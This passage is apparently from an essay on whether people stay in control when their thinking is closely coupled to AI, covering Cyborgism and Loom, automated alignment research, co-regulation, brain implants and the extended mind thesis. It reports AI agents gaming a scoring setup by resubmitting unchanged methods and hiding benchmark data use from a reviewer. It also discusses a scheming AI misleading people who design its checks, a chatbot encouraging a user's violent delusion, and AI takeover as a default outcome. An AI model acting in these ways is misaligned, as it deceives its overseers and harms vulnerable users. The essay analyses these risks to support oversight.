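In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people to choose the goals, frame the hypotheses, set the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the preparatory work. He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, converting figures and plotting graphs. He thought machines would eventually do most thinking alone, and guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500 before then.

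Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, published *Augmenting Human Intellect* two years later. He treated a trained person and their language, tools and methods as a single unit, much as Hutchins later treated a cockpit. He hoped to help people understand complex problems as well as solve them. Neither man needed to worry much about the machine having its own aims. A computer in 1962 ran whatever program someone had loaded, so control stayed with whoever set the goals.

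### A text predictor without goals

*Cyborgism* (2023), by the independent AI safety researcher Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a researcher who writes as Janus, adapts this idea to language models. It proposes a way to speed up alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people want. OpenAI had recently published a plan for AI systems to do more and more of this research under human supervision. Dupuis and Janus objected that an AI needs the same abilities to do research on its own as it does to take power from people. They think AI will take power by default, and they wanted to get as much useful thinking out of it as possible before then, without making that happen sooner.

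Their proposal relies on the difference between agents and text predictors. An *agent* behaves as though it has goals and chooses actions to reach them. A *base model* is a language model that has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the document and asks for the next prediction. If the document starts with a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since real documents do both.

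Dupuis and Janus call such a system a simulator. In their account, it has no preference about where the text goes, treats the text so far as something that has already happened, and never makes a less accurate prediction to bring about a later result.

Developers usually train base models further to turn them into helpful assistants. Dupuis and Janus think this removes much of what makes them useful:

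| Property of a base model | Why it is a fault in an assistant | Why it helps a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the text lead to very different results | It wanders off the task | It can follow any line of thought |
| It works from a limited stretch of text | It loses the thread | It looks at a problem afresh |
| It has no fixed character or situation | It loses touch with the facts | It can reason from many viewpoints, including impossible ones |
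| Its output varies a lot in quality | Its worst answers are bad | The best of many attempts can be very good |

Dupuis and Janus also consider it dangerous to give a base model the qualities it lacks and an agent needs: goals, reliability, long-term coherence and a grip on reality. A system that only answers questions or carries out orders needs most of these too, so building one also brings powerful agents closer. They propose leaving the model as it is and having a person supply what is missing. The result is a "cyborg", a person who uses a base model almost as part of their own thinking. They write that this person is in control because "the human is the only one steering".

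### Loom

Their main example of a suitable tool is Loom, a program that Janus wrote for working with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Loom displays text as a tree. The user asks for several continuations of a passage, reads them side by side, and picks one to continue from. The user can also return to any earlier point to try another branch, and can prune a branch if the model's text contains a mistake or becomes incoherent. The user also learns how the model behaves, because a set of continuations is a small sample of everything it might have written.

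Janus reports in an appendix that they typically generated fewer than five continuations at a time, but sometimes as many as 100, and chose again within a paragraph or so. They wrote very little themselves, often only half a sentence or a single word. Their largest tree was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300. Janus found they could steer the text wherever they wished this way, though they could control only so much at once, and they called the nature of the control "mysterious".

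The authors' case for cyborgism can be set out as follows:

1. When an AI with its own preferences takes part in someone's thinking, those preferences can steer it, and people usually can't see them.
2. A base model has no such preferences.
3. With the right tools and enough practice, a person can steer a base model precisely.
4. Researchers who work this way can do valuable alignment research that they could not do before.
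5. Coupling researchers to base models can therefore speed up alignment research while leaving the researchers in control.

The case that people stay in control depends mostly on the claim that a person can steer the model precisely. A model without goals has none that conflict with the person's, but that isn't enough to put the person in control. Wind and current have no goals either, yet they carried the *Royal Majesty* off course without its officers noticing.

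The evidence that people can steer this well is thin, and consists mainly of Janus's account of about six months of intensive use, which began with fiction and historical simulations. Janus says that GPT-3 was too weak to help much directly with alignment research, and that the main benefit was learning how language models behave. That learning was useful, and included noticing strange behaviour that other people had missed, but it doesn't show that the resulting thoughts went where Janus wanted.

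### The failures its authors foresaw

Dupuis and Janus warn that their method might not work, or might only speed up existing kinds of research a little. They also warn that usefulness and agency are hard to separate, and compare the problem to improving a missile. An engineer can refine the missile's shape and the aiming system on the ground, but wind and vibration limit its accuracy until someone installs a computer that steers it in flight. Each improvement moves a little more of the goal-seeking into the machine. Similarly, someone who has recorded thousands of a researcher's choices in Loom will be tempted to train a model to make those choices.

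The authors consider dual use the weakest part of their plan. A tool that helps alignment researchers think would probably also help people trying to build more powerful AI. The authors suggest avoiding public demonstrations and, if necessary, keeping tools secret, but they expect these barriers to weaken as the tools improve. They would abandon the project if the risk became too great.

They also admit that people might build a cyborg in which the human is not the source of agency, a central difficulty for the proposal. Nobody had a formal account of agency that would identify such a case, so for the time being the plan relied on the researchers' good judgment.

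### "The only one steering"

In the discussion below the post, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger said the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to say whether a person keeps control of the cyborg they join. Dupuis agreed that this was important and replied that the whole point was to work out how to build systems in which the human stays fully in control, so an answer was critical. Krueger thought a clean, well-understood interface between person and AI would help. The exchange did not resolve the objection, because it left human control as a research goal rather than an established property of cyborgs. Someone who joins a cyborg before that research is finished risks losing control.

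Another commenter, who liked the proposal, called the claim about steering false if "stated unconditionally", because some steering also happens inside the model. A base model has learned from human writing which ideas tend to follow which, and this shapes every continuation before the person sees it. The text can also contain characters with goals. If a researcher asks for a dialogue with a cunning adviser, a model that predicts text well will produce advice that serves the adviser's goals, even though it has no goals of its own. The commenter still expected cyborgism to strengthen human agency for at least a decade, but wanted people to investigate this instead of treating it as a hunch.

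The origin of Loom shows how mixed the steering can be. While Janus was looking for a better way to explore branching text, a character in one of GPT-3's stories mentioned a "Loom of Time". Janus had another character ask about it, and one branch produced an operating manual for an interface to many possible worlds. Janus says this put into words something already in their mind and could not have happened without their selections, but they had not chosen or expected a manual. They then built the program and named it Loom. Calling the person "the only one" steering is too strong for this case, though how far choosing among a model's suggestions amounts to steering needs separate analysis.

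Krueger suggested that someone who becomes a cyborg without understanding it might be in control, might be controlled by the machine part, or might end up somewhere in the middle. A third commenter thought "something else" was more accurate than "something in the middle", and expected a goal that neither part had to begin with. This could happen if a researcher picks the more exciting of two continuations and the model continues in that style, so that the researcher's next options are more exciting too. After 100 rounds, the pair might be developing a dramatic theory that the researcher never set out to find and the model had no preference for. The post says in a footnote that the human and AI together function as an agent, which leaves open whose goals that agent has.

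The same commenter thought that aligning a cyborg might be easier in many ways than aligning an AI, because the human's speed limits how quickly a cyborg can do damage and people have long experience of technologies that influence thought. Human psychology could make it harder in other ways. A user called Flipnash described losing the barrier between one's own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the game controller, and warned that this leaves a person open to being hurt by what the characters say. Janus had experienced this too, and had designed interfaces to encourage it, on the principle that a good interface is invisible. Janus added that seeing many continuations at once makes each one look arbitrary, which partly breaks the immersion. That probably helps, but a person who can't tell which thoughts came from the model doesn't know which ones to check.

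A further objection concerns speed. If a model can do a share *p* of the work and the person must do the rest, then even an infinitely fast model can speed up the whole by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − p)

If a model does half of a task and a person does the rest at their usual speed, they can finish at most 2 times as fast as the person working alone. If the model does 90%, the limit is 10 times. Because of this limit, known as Amdahl's law, one commenter expected autonomous agents to outcompete "cyborgs", people who work closely with AI. People might give up steering the model because it is slow, even if their steering is sound.

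### When the predictor became an agent

The leading models of 2026 are trained to act as agents. Their developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a good score. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on technical alignment, calls this change a "pivot" and says the models before it seemed especially nice. Users can no longer rely on models having no goals, though this kind of training doesn't prove that a model has secret long-term ambitions. The absence of goals was the main reason to believe that a person coupled to a model was safe from a rival's influence.

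Some developers publish their base models, so a researcher can still work with one, but it lacks much of what makes the leading models useful. A researcher who uses a leading model stays in control only if the model's goals fit the researcher's own or the researcher can notice when they don't. Cyborgism was supposed to help solve the problem of making those goals fit.

Dupuis and Janus had also predicted that agents would be poor research assistants until shortly before they became an existential threat. Agents have become good assistants. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervision and training on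 correct answers, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers a wider range of problems. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed and tried training methods, and saw one another's results.

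The agents' score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved. For example, if the original model scores 0.4 on a benchmark and a perfect model would score 1, a method that raises the score to 0.7 closes half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. They also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

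Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky ones. Stronger evidence comes from a second comparison, in which Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas made no difference to the final scores.

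### Where research still depends on human judgment

Licklider's division of labour left people to choose goals, frame hypotheses, set criteria and evaluate results. In the August study, the agents framed the hypotheses and benchmarks provided most of the evaluation. People still chose the ten failures and the benchmarks that defined success. Those choices mattered a great deal, because agents that worked on a single benchmark found methods that did not generalise. People also had to decide what counted as cheating. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for reasons such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, or hiding the use of benchmark data from the automated reviewer.

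Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine what the agents find. But much alignment research has no benchmark that settles whether an idea is good. Their examples are scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people struggle to check, and finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. On such problems someone has to judge the research itself, and the August study didn't test whether agents can do that. Its suggestion that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers therefore applies only to problems that have such a benchmark.

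Mistakes are also more dangerous when a score can't settle whether the work is right. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because people can miss an automated researcher's errors on tasks that are hard to supervise. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on better ways to evaluate research, which might reduce the share that people must judge unaided. The essay then considers what changes if the AI might be scheming. An AI that wanted to mislead people would have a strong reason to do so when helping to design their checks.

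### Regulating the pair

If an AI has its own goals and still takes part in human thinking, one response is to look for control in the interaction between person and AI, rather than in either one. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *Position* that safety and alignment have to come from "co-regulation", in which person and AI continually shape and limit each other, and that constraining the AI from outside cannot achieve them.

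Gutoreva and colleagues observe that ordinary oversight assumes the supervisor is separate from the thing supervised. To oversee an AI, a person needs to pay attention to the right things, consider the relevant options and decide which sources to trust, but AI now influences all three. A recommendation system selects what a person sees, and a chatbot combines searching, filtering and summarising into one fluent answer. They call this influence on thinking before conscious thought begins "System 0", a term from earlier work by Chiriatti and others. If it exists, a person can review every answer carefully and still do so within limits that the AI has set. They conclude that misalignment is a property of the whole human-AI system, and that designers should treat it as one.

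Augmentation proposals would have people keep responsibility for goals, values and interpretation, while AI contributes pattern-finding and large-scale inference. They say systems should show where claims come from, express uncertainty, make it easy to compare sources and prompt users to verify claims when the stakes are high. Gutoreva and colleagues accept delegating tasks in itself, but are concerned about people handing over evaluation without having decided to, and without new habits to replace the old ones.

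They anticipate the objection that a statistical program can't share intentions with a person, and reply that their claim is about the effects of the interaction and doesn't require the AI to have a mind. They answer the suggestion that older methods of supervising automation are enough by arguing that AI agents working through long tasks can change the strategies people use to supervise them. They also admit that nobody has directly validated the framework, that System 0 is still a theoretical proposal, and that ideas developed for chatbots may not apply to agents.

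That last limitation is serious because an agent can work for hours without any exchange with a person. During that time, only the permissions someone set beforehand regulate it, and the position paper treats that kind of external constraint as inadequate. Gutoreva and colleagues make a good case that external constraint isn't enough, but their case that co-regulation can replace it is much weaker.

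The position is also ambiguous about who is in charge. Gutoreva and colleagues write that co-regulation maintains "active human control", but their glossary defines it as an arrangement in which "neither party fully controls the epistemic outcome", meaning what the pair ends up believing. They also suggest mutual information, a statistic for how much one series of decisions reveals about another, as a sign of how closely person and AI are coupled. It can't show which of them leads. If a person and an AI answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, half of them with yes, and always agree, the mutual information is one bit per question whether the person copies the AI or the AI copies the person.

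Co-regulation would keep the person in control only if it were unequal. The AI would have to change course when the person objects, and the person would have to base those objections on some knowledge or source that the AI had not already filtered. If the two still disagreed, the person's decision would have to prevail, and it would also have to govern anything the AI does while the person is away.

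### Joining the brain to the machine

The most literal proposal for staying in control is to connect the brain to AI through an implant. Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who has described symbiosis with AI as the long-term aim of his brain-implant company, Neuralink. Musk argues that people can take in a lot of information through their eyes but express themselves slowly, by speaking or typing. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that for a fast AI, communicating with a person would be like talking to a tree. In his view, a high-speed connection would let people keep up, and so keep their wishes relevant to what AI does. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk explains why he believes humans are already cyborgs* describes this symbiosis as science fiction for now, but notes that some people already control prosthetic limbs through brain-computer interfaces.

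Similarly, *Cyborgism* describes its core aim as reducing the limits on communication between person and model. Its speculative later steps include personalising models, sharing those models between people to form "hiveminds", and prompting a model with recordings of brain activity. It calls the eventual result a neocortex prosthesis, but warns that it was written with very little knowledge of the brain.

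In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister dispute the assumption about speed. They estimate that people process about 10 bits of information per second in tasks such as typing and competitive memorising, although the senses gather around a billion. If thinking is this slow, a faster connection to a computer won't help much. They predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that a telephone would work just as well.

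An implant might add to a person's thinking as well as transmit it, but the extra thinking would happen in the device, and there would be fewer ways to tell who is in control. One commenter on *Cyborgism* argued that keeping an enhanced brain from doing something disastrous is the alignment problem again, with the added requirement that the solution be compatible with living tissue.

An implant that can write to the brain as well as read from it could also remove a protection that ordinary tools give people. Gutoreva and colleagues describe the importance of *source monitoring*, the ability to remember whether one saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. Someone who reads a model's paragraph on a screen knows where it came from, so they can put it aside and look for other evidence. If a suggestion arrived as a thought, they might not know that it came from the model. They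 would then lose what Seifert and Hutchins, writing about navigation teams, described as access to the error, because they would have nothing outside their own thinking to inspect.

A person with such an implant would stay in control only if they could tell the device's contributions from their own, reject them, and switch the device off while still being able to judge what it had been doing. The manufacturer, or anyone who broke into the device, would also have to be unable to change what it writes to the brain. Present implants mainly carry signals out of the brain, to move a cursor or a prosthetic limb, so nobody has yet tried to meet these conditions with an implant connected to an advanced AI.

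## If a tool is part of a mind, is its judgment the person's own?

One of the best-known arguments in recent philosophy of mind also starts with an imaginary brain implant and concludes that even tools outside the head can be part of a person's mind.

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes three people who must decide whether a shape on a screen will fit into a slot. The first rotates the shape in imagination. The second can press a button that rotates it on the screen. The third lives in the future and has an implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does. It seems natural to count the implant's work as part of the third person's thinking, but the button sets off the same kind of computation. The obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and Clark and Chalmers object that whether the skull matters is the point in dispute.

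People already use such a button in Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button. Players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, as well as to put it in place.

The rule behind these examples is the *parity principle*. When something outside the head does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking. The extended mind thesis therefore assigns the outside part to one person, whereas distributed cognition can describe a cockpit as a cognitive system without assigning the process to anyone in particular.

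### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he needs to know. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too.

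Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say the same about Otto, because the entry in his notebook guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers. They also imagine a twin with a brain exactly like Otto's, whose notebook has 51st Street by mistake, so he walks there instead. Since the two brains are the same, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the difference in belief lies in the notebooks.

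An obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, replies that one could describe Inga in the same way, as someone who believes that her memory holds the address and then consults it. Nobody does, because the extra step explains nothing. This reply works only if Otto uses the notebook as unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of his case, and a language model shares some of them:

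| Condition | Otto's notebook | A language model in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable availability | He always carries it and rarely acts without it | It is usually on the user's phone, but an outage or a new price can remove it |
| Easy access | He finds entries without difficulty | A question takes seconds to type |
| Automatic endorsement | He believes what he reads in it | Some users accept answers at once, and others check them |
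| Past endorsement | He wrote each entry because he believed it | The user has never seen most answers before |

Clark and Chalmers are confident about the first three conditions but call past endorsement "arguable", since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception without ever endorsing them. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions. Clark's later list leaves out past endorsement. He judged that mobile access to Google would still fail, because people don't automatically believe what they find there.

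In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. This makes it likely that people will absorb language models into their thinking, as they absorbed writing. But whether a particular model's answers have the same standing as Otto's notebook entries depends on how a person uses them.

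### The mathematician's pencil

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." They accuse Clark of the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is inferring that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with that mind. They point out that the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it.

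They think that whether something is cognitive depends on what goes on inside it. They propose that cognition involves *non-derived content*, which is meaning that doesn't depend on a convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street only because people have agreed how to read such marks, but Inga's brain states have their meaning without any such agreement. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

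Clark answers the point about content by imagining Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later. He thinks we would surely count those pictures as part of a Martian's memory, although the words get their meaning from convention. He also thinks the critics are wrong to ask whether a single part of a system, such as a pencil or a neuron, is cognitive. *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), a post on a blog about the dispute, quotes him calling that idea "almost unintelligible". *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, his fuller reply, attributes much of the dispute to failures of communication.

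His reply about ownership is the most useful one for the question of control. He suggests that close coupling helps to explain why the two halves of a brain belong to one larger system instead of being two separate processors. *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), from the same blog, accepts that this idea is important but argues that owning something doesn't settle whether it is a thinking part or just a tool.

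The critics are right that coupling alone does not make a tool part of a mind. As Adams and Aizawa say, a person could carry a rock everywhere and trust it completely, and the rock would not become a memory. But part of their evidence is out of date. To show that devices process information differently from brains, they pointed out that brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while common electronics could not. Machines now do all three. Adams and Aizawa could still reply that the machines do them by different processes, or that a model's words get their meaning from human convention.

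But if a language model did pass their test, it would be doing some thinking. That alone wouldn't make the thinking the user's, just as a colleague's thinking doesn't become the user's. For someone who wants to stay in control, whether the model thinks matters less than whose thinking the result is. Close coupling can't settle whose thinking it is by itself, because the person and the model influence each other. If that influence is enough to make the model part of the person, one needs a further reason to deny that it also makes the person part of the model.

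Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, propose such a further requirement. They defend the main argument for the extended mind against the charge that it is fallacious, but think that cognition spreads over a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for the meaningful work it does. Otto and his notebook could plausibly qualify, because if he arrives at 53rd Street and finds no museum, he can cross out the entry and find the right address. It is much less clear that anything beyond the person takes responsibility when a person works with a language model.

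Even if the extended mind thesis is right and a tool can be part of a person's mind, that doesn't settle whether the tool's judgments are the person's own. A person's visual system is part of their mind, yet two equal lines can look unequal to someone who has just measured them and knows they are equal. Unwanted thoughts also come from a person's own mind without expressing what the person thinks. Judgment requires reasons that the person could give, and a neuron or a chatbot doesn't provide those reasons just by being part of the person's mind.

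### Integration by degrees

The philosopher Richard Heersmink treats integration as a matter of degree instead of drawing a sharp boundary. Besides information flow, trust and personalisation, the dimensions that Osler quotes from him include how accessible the tool is, how long the coupling lasts, how easily the person can interpret the information, how far the tool transforms their thinking, and how transparent it is in use. A tool is *transparent* in this sense when the person using it thinks about the task and not the tool, as someone writing with a pen thinks about the words. A language model can therefore be highly transparent even while its workings remain obscure.

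Otto's notebook rates high on nearly all of these dimensions, while a metro map used on a weekend trip rates low on most. A language model can move up the scale within weeks as someone starts to use it for everything and it stores more about them. A tool can also rate high on some dimensions and low on others. For example, a programmer might use a model all day and exchange a great deal of information with it, but still distrust every line it produces.

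Heersmink's approach describes these differences better than a yes-or-no test does, but none of his dimensions measures whether the tool is accurate or whether the person could overrule it. A high rating therefore shows that much depends on the tool, but not whether the tool helps or harms. In *The Extracted Mind*, Loock argues that advanced tools might even extract states, processes and skills from the person instead of extending them, a difference that the combined performance of person and tool might not reveal.

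### Endorsement and checking

Under Clark's condition of automatic endorsement, a tool counts as part of someone's mind only if that person usually accepts its information without critical scrutiny. But people need that scrutiny to stay in control, because someone who never scrutinises an answer can't notice that it is wrong.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, whereas people should check a language model's answers because models tend to be overconfident. They conclude that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended". For AI closely coupled to a person's thinking, they prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term *AI extender*, because it doesn't require the person to endorse the AI's answers automatically. If Margondai and colleagues are right, the people for whom a model best meets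 Clark's conditions for being part of the mind are those who use it least carefully.

Suppose someone asks a model 50 questions a day and 2% of the answers are wrong. If they accept every answer, they pick up an average of one false belief a day, or 365 a year. If they check every answer, they pick up far fewer, but they are treating the model as a reference book rather than as part of their mind.

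Otto doesn't face this choice, because he judged each entry to be true when he wrote it. He can trust it later without relying on anyone else's judgment. Clark and Chalmers thought they might do without this condition of past endorsement, and perhaps they can when deciding what counts as a belief. But it matters more than the other three conditions when deciding whether a judgment is the person's own, because a language model's new answer may be reliable, available and easy to get even though the user has never judged it.

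Users can recover some of this protection by endorsing a kind of answer in advance. A translator who has checked several hundred of a model's translations of engineering terms has good reason to accept the next one at a glance. That record may not justify the same trust for legal terms or a new version of the model.

The model's owner can also change it without the user noticing. Osler recounts the philosopher Robert Clowes's example of Cloud-Otto, who keeps a list of his favourite places in New York in an app. The company changes its free service, and the app starts to show him a general top ten instead. Cloud-Otto keeps visiting the listed places as if they were his own favourites, though the company now chooses them. Clark and Chalmers had asked whether Otto would believe information that someone else had put in his notebook, but left the question open.

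*The Extended Mind* (1998) suggests that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies this idea to restrictions on AI systems that people think with. It argues that disrupting such a system needs a justification proportionate to what is lost, even if the system only supports thinking and isn't part of it. That may give users a fair complaint when a company withdraws a model they depend on. It doesn't give them control over the model, and their need to complain shows how much control the company has. The company can change the model overnight for everyone who uses it, which nobody can do to people's biological memories.

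### When the tool confirms a delusion

Osler uses a version of Otto with a chatbot to show what high integration can do to memory. Otto trusts the chatbot, which stores his conversations, and uses it constantly. When he asks for his favourite places in New York, it includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist. It might even generate a picture of him there, and he might then seem to remember the visit. In Osler's account, Otto remembers through the chatbot, so the mistake is a failure in his own remembering as well as a false statement he accepts.

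She is more concerned with cases in which the error starts with the user, such as that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle. Chail believed he was a Sith assassin, a *Star Wars* villain, avenging a massacre by British troops in India in 1919. He could have written the same plan in a diary, but the chatbot also responded to what he told it. When he described his identity as an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he considered acting early, it encouraged him by saying the plan was still viable.

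People often test their sense of reality against someone else's. A person who hears ringing may ask others in the room whether they hear it too. Two people can reinforce each other's mistakes, as when a couple share a false memory and each grows more confident because the other agrees. But a partner can also remember the event differently or look worried. Osler points out that a chatbot usually takes the user's version of events as its starting point. In her example, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's language model, how to recover a huge inheritance that their mother has hidden in a Swiss vault. Claude treats the story as a difficult family situation and suggests talking to the mother or finding a lawyer.

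Osler suggests that this may have helped turn Chail's delusion into action. The psychiatrists Eugen Bleuler and Karl Jaspers observed that people with delusions often don't act on them. Bleuler wrote that none of the patients who believed they were generals had tried to behave like one. A chatbot that affirms a private belief might make it feel shared, and so more real. Osler calls this speculative, and a single case can't confirm it, since Chail might have gone to Windsor without the chatbot. Her more general point has better support. Companies can train models to flatter less and check more facts, but a model usually can't verify what someone's mother owns or how an argument at home really went.

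The case also shows why it isn't enough for the person to set the goal. Chail set the goal and the chatbot supported it, which matches the division of labour that early augmentation proposals recommended. A court sentenced him for treason, so the law treated the decision as his. The chatbot took the place of people who might have objected, though it didn't replace his judgment with its own.

### Systems without a centre

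In all these examples, one person is at the centre and the tools are extensions. As Clark writes in a passage quoted by *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound". The review also raises the possibility that the internet could reverse this arrangement, with a machine at the centre and people as its extensions. An AI agent that works alone for hours, asks a person one question when it gets stuck, and then continues would look much like this. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) seriously considered a related possibility for a language model that looks up passages from 58 of Clark's publications before it answers. They concluded that the model did not qualify as an extended system in its own right.

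Distributed cognition doesn't assume that a cognitive system has a centre. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) gives the example of a queue at a counter. People's positions in the queue record who arrived before whom, though perhaps nobody in it could recite the whole order, and each person's place in the record disappears when they leave. Hutchins looks for centres and boundaries by finding where information flows most densely, and says that some systems have several centres or none. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, concludes that in the systems these researchers usually study, control often doesn't clearly belong to any one organism.

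The amount of information someone contributes is a poor guide to whether they are in control. A captain who says "stop" adds very little information to a ship's navigation, but that word can determine what the ship does next. Similarly, a language model may write most of the text while a person makes the few decisions that matter, or a person may write a great deal without deciding anything. Identifying the person in control therefore requires a test based on reasons and responsibility.

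### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed such a test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They were writing about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Many people agreed that humans should keep "meaningful control" over such weapons, but not on what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that having a human present, or even pressing the button, was not enough. They built on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Their account has two conditions:

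- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its people and machines, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** what the system does traces back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its GPS receiver lost the satellite signal, failed on tracking. The officers had good reason to avoid the shallow water near Nantucket, but the ship stopped responding to that reason once its estimated position drifted from its real one. It probably also failed on tracing, because neither the officers nor the instruments' makers seem to have understood how the instruments would work together.

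A closely coupled person and language model can be better at tracking than any of that equipment. Suppose a hospital manager spends an afternoon working with a model on rules for which patients get appointments first. When the manager mentions that some patients live three hours away, the model redrafts the rules within seconds. If the manager had cared about something else, the rules would have been different.

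But a tool can respond to the user's wishes without responding to the relevant reasons. Chail's chatbot followed his wishes closely, and reasons against killing someone had no effect on its replies. The manager's own reasons may also have come from the model. If its first draft ranks patients only by how long they have waited, the manager may start to think of fairness only in terms of waiting. The rules will then fit the manager's reasons perfectly, much as the autopilot's estimate agreed with the GPS position it had just been reset to. Real tracking would require some reasons from outside the exchange, such as what patients and nurses have told the manager.

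Tracing is harder for a close pair to meet, because people pay less attention to a tool that is transparent in use. After 40 rounds of revision, the manager may not remember who suggested a rule that moves patients down the list when they miss an appointment. The rule is still the manager's own judgment, even if the model wrote every word, as long as the manager can explain why it is there, see that it will penalise people who depend on unreliable buses, and answer for keeping it. But if the manager can say only that the rule seemed sensible at the time, it doesn't trace back to anyone who understands it. The model's developers don't have that understanding either, because they know the model's general weaknesses but have never seen this hospital.

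A closely coupled pair can therefore meet both conditions, but coupling only helps them respond quickly to each other. The person still has to bring reasons from elsewhere and understand the result well enough to defend it. Co-regulation, in which person and AI continually adjust to each other, makes both responsive, but meaningful human control requires the system to respond to human reasons specifically. Close coupling isn't necessary either. A manager who has the model draft the rules overnight and spends the morning testing them against 20 real patients' cases may have more control over the rules than one who wrote every sentence with the model.

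## Does choosing among a machine's suggestions amount to steering?

A hospital manager who tests a model's rules on 20 patients' cases is working harder than most people do with a model's output. More often the machine proposes something, and the person picks an option, edits it a little or approves it. Email autocomplete works this way, as do coding agents that ask permission before running a command and, in a more elaborate form, the branching text editor Loom. In each case the person makes the final decision, but that decision controls only what it can still change.

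### What twenty choices can carry

The number of options limits how much information a choice can contribute. In information theory, a *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who picks one of *n* options contributes at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among four contributes at most 2 bits, and twenty such choices contribute at most 40.

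A page of text holds far more information than the twenty choices. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of printed English, and from their success he estimated that each letter carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The figure is low because the preceding letters usually make the next one easy to guess. At one bit per letter, a 500-word text of about 3,000 letters and spaces holds very roughly 3,000 bits, and the twenty choices account for little more than 1% of them. At the same rate, a word carries about 6 bits, so someone who types seven words of their own adds about as much information as all twenty choices.

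Still, 40 bits are enough to single out one text from about 1.1 trillion, so a patient chooser can reach results that the model would almost never produce unaided. The trouble is that the chooser can only pick from what turns up. Suppose the continuation a person would most want appears in 1% of the model's samples. The chance that a menu of *n* samples contains it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Options on the menu | Most bits per choice | Chance that the menu contains the 1% option |
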